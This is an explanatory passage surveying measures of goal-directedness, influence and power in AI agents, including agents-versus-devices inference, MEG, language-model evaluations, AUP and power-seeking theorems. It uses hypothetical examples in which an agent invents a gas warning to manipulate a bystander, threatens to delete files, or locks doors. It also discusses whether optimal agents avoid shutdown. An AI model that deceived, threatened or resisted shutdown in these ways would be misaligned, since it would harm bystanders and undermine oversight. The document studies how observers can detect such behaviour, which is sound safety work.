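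An agent can even influence others by refusing to change. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mixed large, medium and small models from one family, each starting with its own meaningless label, and let them exchange labels until they agreed. In all seven families, the groups settled on the strongest model's label most often. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to stronger models keeping more closely to the majority label in their own memory, so other labels have less effect on what they say. A model that always repeated the same label would score zero on the measure from Jaques and colleagues, yet it could lead the whole group to adopt that label.

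### A warning or a manipulation?

In the hall, the gas warning scores 0.168 bits whether the leak is real or the agent invented it to keep the room free for its user. Laustsen and colleagues' results also show that strong influence can either improve or reduce accuracy. Seeing a peer's answer had a strong influence on both the sarcasm and sentiment tasks, but it improved accuracy most on the sarcasm task and generally reduced it on the sentiment task.

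If a task has a correct answer, an observer can count how often messages correct a wrong answer and how often they turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, reran language models with a message removed or its words shuffled. With Qwen3-4B, 5.70% of messages corrected a wrong answer and 1.20% did the reverse. With Gemma-3-4B, messages reduced accuracy on average.

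A bystander's choice of room has no predefined correct answer, but an observer who knows the facts could ask what the bystander would do if they knew them too. If the leak is real, an informed bystander would avoid room 3, and the warning moves the actual bystander towards that choice. If the agent invented the leak, the warning moves the bystander away from what they would choose if informed. The observer can apply this test without knowing the agent's goal.

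The test fails for threats, because a threat can be true. If the agent says it will delete the bystander's files if they enter room 3, and means it, a fully informed bystander would also stay out. The threat removes the option of entering room 3 and keeping the files. A measure of attainable goals would detect that loss, provided the observer's list of goals includes doing both and not just entering the room.

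## Agents versus devices: inferring whether behaviour serves a goal

Measures of influence can't be used to tell whether behaviour serves a goal. If doors 3 and 4 in the hall lock on every visit, the bystander loses the same amount of control whether an AI agent locks them for a purpose or a faulty timer does. A flood can take away far more control without having any goal. Anyone who has to respond still needs to know whether there is a goal, because an agent that finds the doors propped open may come back and remove the props.

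### Stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. With the physical stance, a person works from the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. With the design stance, they ignore the physical details and assume the thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. With the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly.

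The intentional stance works for people almost all the time, and a little even for lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always "wants" the best path to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best one, which is a usable guide to protecting a water pump. Dennett still doesn't count everything as an agent. He excludes a lectern, for example, even though it behaves exactly like a rational being that wants above all to stay where it is, because we already knew that it would stay put and chose the desire to fit, so the description adds no predictive power.

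*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. It leaves out the design stance and compares only two ways of describing a system, as a device that maps inputs directly to outputs or as an agent that acts to achieve a goal. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

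Their third example is the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. It plays well even without searching through future moves. Used this way, it is entirely reactive, but describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Calling a system an agent in this sense therefore doesn't imply that it plans or deliberates internally.

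### Bayes' rule for agents and devices

The observer needs a record of the system's inputs and actions, a set of possible devices and a set of possible goals. The method has three steps.

1. Calculate how probable the recorded actions are if the system is a device. This is an average over all the devices in the set, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand.
2. Calculate how probable they are if the system is an agent, as a weighted average over the goals.
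3. Compare the two with Bayes' rule. If both kinds of system were equally likely at the start, then

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the average over goals and M_d is the average over devices.

Step 2 requires a rule for how an agent with a given goal behaves. Orseau and colleagues assume that it picks one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know the error rate ε, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. For a goal u and a record of T steps, of which T⁺ were among the best available for u, the result is

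π_u = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, T⁺) × Π 1/kₜ, multiplied over all steps t

C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. kₜ is the number of best actions at step t if the action taken was among them, and the number of other actions if it wasn't. M_g is the average of π_u over the goals.

In their experiments, a device reacts to its context, which consists of the type of cell in front of it and its own last action. For each context, the device has a fixed probability of taking each of the A possible actions, and all combinations of probabilities are equally likely beforehand. The device likelihood is then

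M_d = Π (A − 1)! × (T_c,1! × … × T_c,A!) / (T_c + A − 1)!, multiplied over all contexts c

where T_c is the number of visits to context c and T_c,i is the number of times the system took action i there.

Suppose an observer watches a system for ten steps. There are four possible actions and four possible goals, and exactly one action is best for each goal at each step. The system takes the best action for one of the goals at every step. For that goal, T = T⁺ = 10, so π_u is 1/11. The goal has a weight of 1/4, and the others add almost nothing if they fit badly, so the agent likelihood is about 1/44.

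Suppose also that the ten steps fall into four contexts, which the system visits 4, 3, 2 and 1 times, always with the same action in the same context. A context with n visits and one constant action contributes 6/((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)). The four contributions are 1/35, 1/20, 1/10 and 1/4, and their product is 1/28,000. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore

(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/28,000) ≈ 0.998

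The goal is the better explanation because it accounts for all ten actions at once, whereas the device description has to match the action separately in each context. If all ten steps happen in one context, such as a straight corridor, the device likelihood rises to 1/286 and the probability of an agent falls to 0.87. If only eight of the ten actions suit the goal, and the device description fits as well as before, the probability falls further, to 0.61.

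### Trajectories in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four balloons. The experimenter chose each path. The goals were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. With six types of cell and four possible last actions, there are 24 contexts and about 10¹⁴ different devices that always react the same way to a given context.

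The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A lower figure means a better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Almost 0 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | Almost 0 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
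| Taking a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| Abandoning one balloon for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Almost 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The roundabout route is stronger evidence of a goal than the straight path to the magenta balloon, even though it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It gives the observer many more actions to judge, and enough of them led towards the blue balloon to outweigh the detours.

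Orseau and colleagues argue that a simple rule for turning at walls explains the wall-following path without any intention to avoid walls, though that goal wasn't in the set of goals.

When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, no single goal explained the whole path. The basic version of the method gave an agent figure of 92.14, which favoured a device over an agent by odds of about a trillion to one. The figure of 30.30 comes from a version that lets an agent change its goal with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, so rare changes of goal count as agent-like. An observer who rules out such changes could mistake an agent that receives new instructions halfway through a task for a device.

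The random path shows a weakness of the method. Giving each of the four actions a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is better than either explanation. The calculation still assigns "device" a probability of 0.92, because it has to divide the probability between only two options. It is therefore worth checking whether the more probable explanation beats chance.

These small sets of devices and goals were chosen for a demonstration. In the general theory, Orseau and colleagues consider every device that a computer program can describe and favour shorter programs by giving each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. Including every program creates another difficulty, because one of them is a general planner that takes a goal as its input. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, and that description is only slightly longer than the descriptions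 of the goal and the planner combined. As a result, the agent explanation's advantage over the device explanation, measured in bits, can never exceed the length of the planner, however long the observer watches.

Penalizing slow programs would make it harder to describe a planner as a device. But the penalty would not apply to the planning in the agent explanation, so almost everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of the goal's description. They present the resulting probability as subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

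### How much a goal improves on chance

MacDermott and colleagues define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing.

A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because a clumsy agent and a skilful one can pursue the same goal. For every level of success that is possible with a given utility function (their term for a reward function), MEG therefore uses the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and how well it does. In an MDP, these policies have the form

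π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q_β(s, a))

where Q_β(s, a) is the expected utility of taking action a in state s, adjusted for the randomness of later choices. The number β expresses how strongly the agent prefers better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows without limit it always takes a best action.

With a known utility function U, the measure is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/A) ) ], where the maximum is over β

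The first logarithm measures how well the model predicts the actual action, and the second how well a uniform guess over A actions does.

In one example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right with equal probability and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy also does so 80% of the time, and the log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves averages −0.50 nats. The average for a coin toss is −0.69 nats, and MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69 nats, or one bit.

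Often the observer has no particular utility function in mind. MEG for a class of utility functions is the highest MEG for any function in the class. The observer can also name a set of variables T, in which case the class contains every utility function that depends only on those variables. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, someone suspects that a content recommender is trying to influence users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction, so T would be those preferences.

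MEG has several useful properties.

- Multiplying a utility function by a constant or adding one doesn't change the score.
- The score is zero for a uniformly random policy. It reaches its maximum, the sum of log A over all decisions, when the system always takes the only best action.
- A system can't score above zero for a utility function that it has no way of affecting.
- If the system can influence one set of variables only through another, its score for the intermediate set is at least as high.

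Because of this last property, an observer doesn't have to wait for a distant goal to become visible. If an agent's actions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, then the agent is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as it is towards next week.

β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores the same 0.69 nats as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues explain that MEG measures how unlikely a system's level of success is to be an accident. They suggest giving worse-than-random performance a negative sign if an observer wants to treat the cases differently. Someone looking for systematic harm to a bystander might prefer to keep the unsigned version and look at the direction separately.

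#### The cliff experiment

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a 4-by-10 gridworld where an agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and wind sometimes pushes the agent towards it. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, and the agent always followed the best policy. They calculated MEG, in nats, both for the true reward function and for a class of reward functions represented by a small neural network.

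| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for an unknown reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward generally drops as the goal gets easier, because many policies do well on an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. However, the score is slightly higher for four squares than for three. The score for an unknown reward stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal region. Its behaviour therefore fits its true goal less well than the narrower goal of reaching only those squares.

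For a single square, the true reward scored higher than the unknown one. That couldn't happen if the search had found the best reward function and the network could represent the true one. But the search can return a second-best solution, so its result is a lower bound.

In the other experiment, the agent took random actions part of the time. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 nats to 2.4 when 10% of actions were random, and to 0.2 at 50%. The fall is probably due to how MEG models mistakes. A policy of the form π_β makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward much less often than mistakes that lose little, but an agent's random moves are as likely to be towards a cliff as in any other direction. *Agents and Devices* models mistakes without regard to how much reward they lose, so its model would suit such an agent better.

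### A probability and an amount

In the ten-step example, a uniform guess among four actions at each step gives the record a probability of 1 in 4¹⁰, which corresponds to 20 bits. If the system always took the only best action for a known goal, MEG is the full 20 bits. Orseau and colleagues' agent explanation improves on chance by only about 14.5 bits, because it loses 2 bits to uncertainty about which of four goals applies and about 3.5 to uncertainty about the error rate. The device explanation improves on chance by 5.2 bits. The difference between the two explanations, about 9.3 bits, gives the probability of 0.998.

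MEG measures the amount of evidence against random behaviour, and it generally grows with the number of decisions. The agents-and-devices method instead gives the probability of one explanation relative to a specific rival. A simple device can have a high MEG, because any regular behaviour counts as non-random.

In a variation on the hall, suppose either of two switches, A and B, can lock doors 3 and 4, and a light shows which switch is working. On each visit, a system presses A, presses B or does nothing. The observer considers only one goal the system might have, which is for the doors to end up locked. A device may react to the light. In the second and third cases, each switch works on five of the ten visits.

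| Switch that works | What the system does | Probability of agent after ten visits | MEG per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Always presses A | 0.86 | 1.58 bits |
| Sometimes A, sometimes B | Always presses the working switch | 0.98 | 1.58 bits |
| Sometimes A, sometimes B | Always presses A | 0.005 | 0.08 bits |

A timer attached to switch A would get the maximum MEG as long as A kept working, because it locks the doors every time and a random system would do so only one time in three. The agents-and-devices method also misjudges the timer, and the probability that it is an agent rises to 0.98 after a hundred visits. This happens because the set of devices used treats "always press A" as one of countless mixtures of the three actions. If the set instead includes devices that repeat a single action apart from occasional errors, the probability stays at about 0.75 however long the observer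 watches. The timer is then much like Dennett's lectern, since saying that it wants the doors locked predicts nothing more than saying that it presses A.

The measures distinguish the timer from an agent once the working switch changes. An observer who suspects that something is pursuing a goal can therefore disable whatever it normally uses and see whether it finds another way. Ten visits are still weak evidence, because the device model has to learn the right action for each light separately, while a person would consider "press whichever switch is lit" a simple rule. More kinds of obstacle would make the test more convincing.

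MacDermott and colleagues likewise suggest that studying behaviour under interventions could help, because MEG applies only to the conditions in which the observer measures it. Two almost identical policies can score very differently if one different action at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. To calculate MEG, the observer must also be able to try out policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. Such a record is enough for the agents-and-devices method if the observer already has a model of the environment from which to work out the best actions.

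Neither measure shows how much the system affects anyone else. The system that presses the working switch gets the same scores whether rooms 3 and 4 are broom cupboards or the only way out of the building, because the calculation doesn't include the bystander. An agent that only sorts its own files can score higher than one that occasionally cuts off a town's water. Even if the observer chooses a bystander's options as the target variables, MEG measures how predictably the agent steers those options, not how many the bystander loses.

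### Is there a right answer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their counterexamples are easy to answer. For example, a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move would behave the same way without the craving. They accept that MEG may already handle this case, because a system scores zero for anything it can't affect.

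Their problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger. It may want the cheese now or want to claim it for later. All these goals can predict the same movements. In the cliff experiment, for example, the goal of reaching the nearest squares explained the agent's behaviour better than the goal of reaching the larger region for which it actually earned rewards. An observer can test some alternatives, for instance by replacing the cheese with other food, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. Adding or leaving out candidate goals can therefore change the result.

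Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese and move at the same time, so each mouse's best move depends on the other's. If one runs away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Finding exact solutions to such problems soon takes too much computation. Holding one mouse's policy fixed avoids this, but then the observer can't tell whether that mouse would adapt if its rival changed strategy, and such adaptation is one of the clearest signs of a goal.

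According to Dennett, whether something has beliefs and desires doesn't depend only on the observer. In his thought experiment, Martians with perfect knowledge of physics predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes while ordering shares. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, which means predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

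The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the objection applies only to which actions, target variables and rival explanations the observer chooses. Once those are fixed, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same score. A score is of little use to someone else unless the observer reports those choices with it.

### Tests on language models

The choice of variables is especially important for language models. With a broad enough class of utility functions, any system that always responds the same way to the same input is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in calculating a language model's MEG for the text it produces. Researchers have instead given models tasks with outcomes outside the text.

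#### Do models use the abilities they have?

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its own abilities:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

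A weak model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than chance. MEG would give a weak model a low score even if it made full use of its abilities.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can take as many noisy measurements of each block as it likes. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a single block's height when it has nothing else to do. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured every block equally carefully.

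Suppose there are five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best two make about 17.5. If a model's measuring ability would allow an average of 17.2 but its towers average 16.1, its score is (16.1 − 15)/(17.2 − 15), or 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in this and three other block-building tasks. Most models didn't fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

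High ability didn't guarantee a high score. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and in a similar order in a test of how willing they were to rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just the particular task.

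In a separate test, Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the prompt encouraged it to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its measuring ability would have allowed.

The formula takes the goal as an input, so an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can't use it. It also measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which conflicts with taking many measurements. A low score may mean that a model is pursuing little of anything or is pursuing something else. The models all date from April 2025 or earlier. The researchers also tried "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, but these often invented the environment's responses, which made systematic testing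 difficult.

#### Distractions and mistaken beliefs

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a complete text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

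When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of all moves were optimal, but 75% of the mistaken ones went towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. A model with no preference between the routes would be expected to do so in half of them.

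Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data that keys usually help a player progress in games. An observer who saw only the grids with a locked door couldn't have told whether the model collected keys only to open doors or was also drawn to the keys themselves.

Some apparent mistakes may come from false beliefs. If a person walks to a shop without knowing that it closed last week, their behaviour serves a goal even though it won't achieve it. To look for such beliefs in the model, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It blurred the walls, but its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average.

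The researchers then calculated the best moves on each reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, ranging from 37% to 88% depending on the type of grid. A measure that compares behaviour only with the real environment would count all these moves as evidence against a goal. The general version of the agents-and-devices method can avoid this because it allows the agent to have an uncertain or mistaken model of its environment. However, the observer has to find out what that model is.

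The evidence for false beliefs has limits. An inaccurate map will sometimes make a wrong move look right by luck. Across all moves, the real grid predicted the model's behaviour slightly better than the single most likely reconstruction, although the reconstruction predicted it better when it allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations that the probe had read, one layer at a time, the model's choices didn't change. They changed only when the researchers intervened in all layers at once, at the map text or just before the model's answer. It is therefore uncertain whether the model uses the map that the probe found to choose its moves.

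## What happens when the assumed goals are wrong

In the experiment with useless keys, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes left the shortest route to pick up a key that opened nothing. An observer who assumed its only goal was to reach the goal square would have counted those moves as mistakes. Most of the measures need a goal space, which can be wrong in three ways. It can leave out goals that people or the agent have. It can contain padding, meaning goals that nobody has. Or it can describe the world badly, by treating states that differ in important ways as the same or by giving goals the wrong weights.

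### Missing goals and padding

Suppose an observer averages the bystander's attainable utility over several goals, each of which gives a utility of 1 for reaching a particular room. If the doors are left alone, the average is 1. Locking doors 3 and 4 reduces attainable utility to 0 for those two rooms and leaves it at 1 for the others. Scrambling reduces it to 0.25 for every room.

| Goals the observer counts | Loss from locking | Loss from scrambling |
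|---|---|---|
| Rooms 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Rooms 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| All four rooms equally | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| All four, with 85% of the weight on room 3 and 5% on each other room | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| All four, plus 96 goals that don't depend on the doors | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The loss from locking equals the total weight on the locked rooms, so it can range from none of the weight to all of it. The loss from scrambling doesn't depend on which rooms are on the list, because scrambling harms every room equally. Locking is worse than scrambling only if the locked rooms have more than three quarters of the weight.

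Padding the set with extra goals doesn't change the ranking here, but it makes both losses look trivial. It also dilutes the scaled AUP penalty. For an agent that locks the doors and has no key, the extra goals raise the scale from 4 to 100 while the total change stays at 2, so the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.02. Individual power, the log₂ of the number of attainable goals, is unaffected by extra goals that nobody can reach. But if 95 attainable and unaffected goals join the original five, the loss from locking drops from 0.74 bits to log₂(100/98), or 0.03 bits. Reporting the loss for each goal separately avoids the dilution.

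### State descriptions do the same work in empowerment

Measuring empowerment requires no list of goals, but the observer still decides which outcomes count as different. Suppose the observer records only whether the bystander is in room 1, in room 2 or somewhere else, which groups rooms 3 and 4 with the hall. Empowerment is then log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits both before and after the locking, so the measured disempowerment is zero. The same description still captures most of the damage from scrambling, since empowerment falls from 1.58 to 0.32 bits, a loss of 1.26 instead of the true 1.32.

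Too much detail in the description also hides a loss. If the description records which door handle the bystander touched last, all five actions have distinguishable results whatever the agent does. Empowerment is then 2.32 bits in all three versions of the hall, so locking and scrambling both appear harmless. Measures of influence on behaviour have a similar weakness. If the observer notes only whether the bystander tries a door, a false gas warning that moves them from door 3 to door 1 registers as no influence.

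A description can also be too coarse in time. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives an example that can be pictured as two buildings, each with two corridors and two rooms at the far end. In the first building, each corridor leads to its own room. In the second, either corridor leads to both rooms. In both buildings, a visitor has 1 bit of empowerment over one step and 1 bit over two steps. But a visitor who has to collect a coat in the left corridor and finish in the right-hand room may be able to do so only in the second building. The paper suggests measuring control over the whole path instead of a single later state, which gives 1 bit in the first building and 2 bits in the second.

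### When the agent's real goal isn't on the list

In the ten-step example for telling agents from devices, the system always took the best action for one of four goals, and the probability that it was an agent came to 0.998. Suppose that goal is missing from the list, and every remaining goal fits only five of the ten steps. There are 252 ways to choose five steps out of ten, and at each of the five other steps the system took one of three actions that weren't best. With the formula from Orseau and colleagues, each goal has a likelihood of

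1/11 × 1/252 × 1/3⁵ = 1/673,596

The average over the remaining goals is the same. The device likelihood is still 1/28,000, so

P(agent | record) = 28,000 / (28,000 + 673,596) ≈ 0.04

The system hasn't changed, and it still pursues its goal without a single mistake.

Adding irrelevant goals to the assumed set does less harm. If the true goal is one of 100 equally weighted goals and the others add almost nothing to the likelihood, the agent likelihood is 1/11 × 1/100 = 1/1,100, and the probability of an agent is 28,000/29,100, or 0.96. With 10,000 goals, the probability falls to 28,000/138,000, or 0.20. The two explanations are equally probable at about 2,500 goals.

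More evidence affects these errors differently. The last column below assumes that the observer watches for twice as long and that everything continues in the same proportions. The device likelihood is then 1/4,851,000.

| Goal space | Agent likelihood, ten steps | Probability of agent, ten steps | Probability of agent, twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True goal among 4 | 1/44 | 0.998 | 0.99998 |
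| True goal among 100 | 1/1,100 | 0.96 | 0.9996 |
| True goal among 10,000 | 1/110,000 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| True goal missing, others fit half the steps | 1/673,596 | 0.04 | 0.00002 |

Watching for longer corrects for unnecessary goals on the list, but if the true goal is missing, it makes the observer more and more confident of the wrong answer. It is therefore safer to list too many goals than too few. Orseau and colleagues also mention weighting reward functions by simplicity, as they do with devices. A goal with a five-bit description would then keep a weight of 1/32 however many complicated goals were added, and the probability after ten steps would be 0.99.

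A coarse model of the environment also lowers the probability. If the observer's map omits a detail that makes one action better than another, two of the four actions may look equally good at every step. Each move is then half as likely under the true goal. Over ten moves, the agent likelihood falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, and with four goals the probability drops to 0.38.

MEG uses the best goal in a class instead of an average over the class, so leaving goals out can only lower the score and adding them can only raise it. A large class therefore creates the opposite risk, that almost anything will seem to have a goal.

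### Why five random goals were enough

The auxiliary reward functions in the small AUP test worlds were random, and none was a goal that any designer had. Turner and colleagues point out that if attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, they would have expected to draw an enormous number of functions before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects", but five were enough.

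The hall example shows how that can happen. Suppose a random function gives each of the five places a value, and an agent without a key can go to the best place it can reach and stay there. Locking doors 3 and 4 reduces its attainable utility whenever the best place is room 3 or room 4, which happens for two functions in five. The chance that attainable utility falls for none of five independent functions is 0.6⁵, or 8%. With 30 functions, the default in the experiments, the chance is about one in five million.

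The assumed goals don't have to resemble the right goal, as long as the same actions make both harder to achieve. Turner and colleagues give the example that someone who goes hiking can't reach the airport as quickly, although hiking and flying have little to do with each other. Lost time, a broken machine or a blocked passage makes many goals harder to achieve at once, so their attainable utilities tend to fall together.

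Random functions are likely to miss a loss that matters to few goals, even if it is serious. If an agent locks two rooms out of a thousand, a random function has only a 0.2% chance of ranking one of them as the best place to be, so five functions have about a 1% chance of detecting the loss, even if the rooms hold somebody's insulin. Drawing more functions raises that chance, but it doesn't help if the description of the world is too coarse. If every function depends only on which room the agent is in, no number of them will detect the destruction of the library in room 4.

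The discount factor γ also matters. When it was low, the auxiliary values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the agent incurred a substantial penalty just for moving.

#### Why SafeLife needed a learned reward

In SafeLife, the agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells. A uniformly random reward function would give each possible view an unrelated number, so learning the value of one view would not help the agent predict the value of another, even if the two differed by a single cell. The agent would therefore need an impractical amount of experience to learn how much reward it could attain. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem by using a learned reward that gives related views related values.

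The researchers suspect that one such reward worked for the same reason as the random ones, which is that destroying a pattern of cells lowers attainable utility for many goals, and so probably for whichever goal the network happens to produce. But a larger goal space wasn't always better. Side effects tended to increase when the network compressed the screen into more numbers, and the more complex auxiliary rewards were harder to learn. The results with four and eight auxiliary rewards surprised the researchers because more rewards had meant fewer side effects in the small worlds. An observer who estimates attainable utilities by training faces the same trade-off, since a richer list of goals is useless if the estimates for them are poor.

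### POWER and the distribution behind it

POWER depends on the distribution D of reward functions, and knowing only that every room is equally likely to be useful doesn't determine it. Suppose staying in the hall is worth 0 to the bystander, and each room is independently worth 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A bystander with n working doors then has a POWER of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that a room suits the bystander | POWER, four doors | POWER, two doors | Loss |
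|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 45% |

Both distributions treat the four rooms alike, but the same two locks matter little to someone who is easy to please and are a serious loss for someone who isn't.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* deals with this dependence by taking any distribution D and considering every way of rearranging which states get which rewards. Suppose the options from one state include a copy of the options from another, where the copy is made by swapping pairs of states. Then the first state has more POWER than the second under at least as many rearrangements as give it less. The proof pairs each rearrangement that favours the second state with one that favours the first.

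Suppose a visitor at a fork can go left to a single room or right to a lobby with three rooms, and cares only about where they end up. If only one of the four rooms has any value, going right is better in three of the four possible placements of that room. If three rooms are equally good and one is bad, going right is better when the bad room is on the left, and otherwise the two directions are equally good. Whatever values the rooms have, going right is better in at least as many arrangements of those values as going left.

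If the single room on the left stands for shutdown, staying on is the better choice under most rearrangements. The paper applies this to the video game Pac-Man, with its usual score removed. The player can die at once by going left or reach thousands of final situations by going elsewhere. For most rearrangements of any reward function, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward does best by staying alive.

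The result holds for any starting distribution, even one that contains a single reward function, so it is much more robust than a calculation with one particular D. However, the majorities apply to one pair of states at a time, so the rearrangements that rank A above B needn't be the ones that rank B above C. Irregular randomness in an environment can also prevent the exact copies that the theorem for long-run rewards requires. And an action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one small example, a state has a POWER of 3/4 and its neighbour has 2/3, yet heading for the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

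### From most goals to a particular agent

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such theorems reveal much about what real AI agents will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The theorem about shutdown concerns keeping options open, and showing that agents will take options away from people requires further argument.

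Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on how states are described. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as ones in which it counts sheep. At the fork, this would mean replacing the single room on the left with a wing of 97. If only one room in the hundred has any value, going left is now better for 97 of its 100 possible locations. Either most agents would choose Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to remedy, or they would value all its states about equally, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what agents want. The second possibility is more plausible. A defender of the theorems could count only the differences between states that real goals are likely to concern, but identifying those differences requires information about goals.

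The most important objection for an observer is that the existence of harmful rearrangements of an agent's values doesn't make the agent more likely to do harm. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two values were swapped, but that doesn't mean the person came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts multiplies the rearrangements that favour crime without making the person any more dangerous. Thorstad (2024) makes an earlier version of this argument in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* and calls the underlying assumption designer neutrality. The theorems leave out the choices developers make when they build and train an agent, which are what an observer would most like to know about.

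*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* concedes that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that its results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Its claim is about what to expect of an arbitrary reward function without further information.

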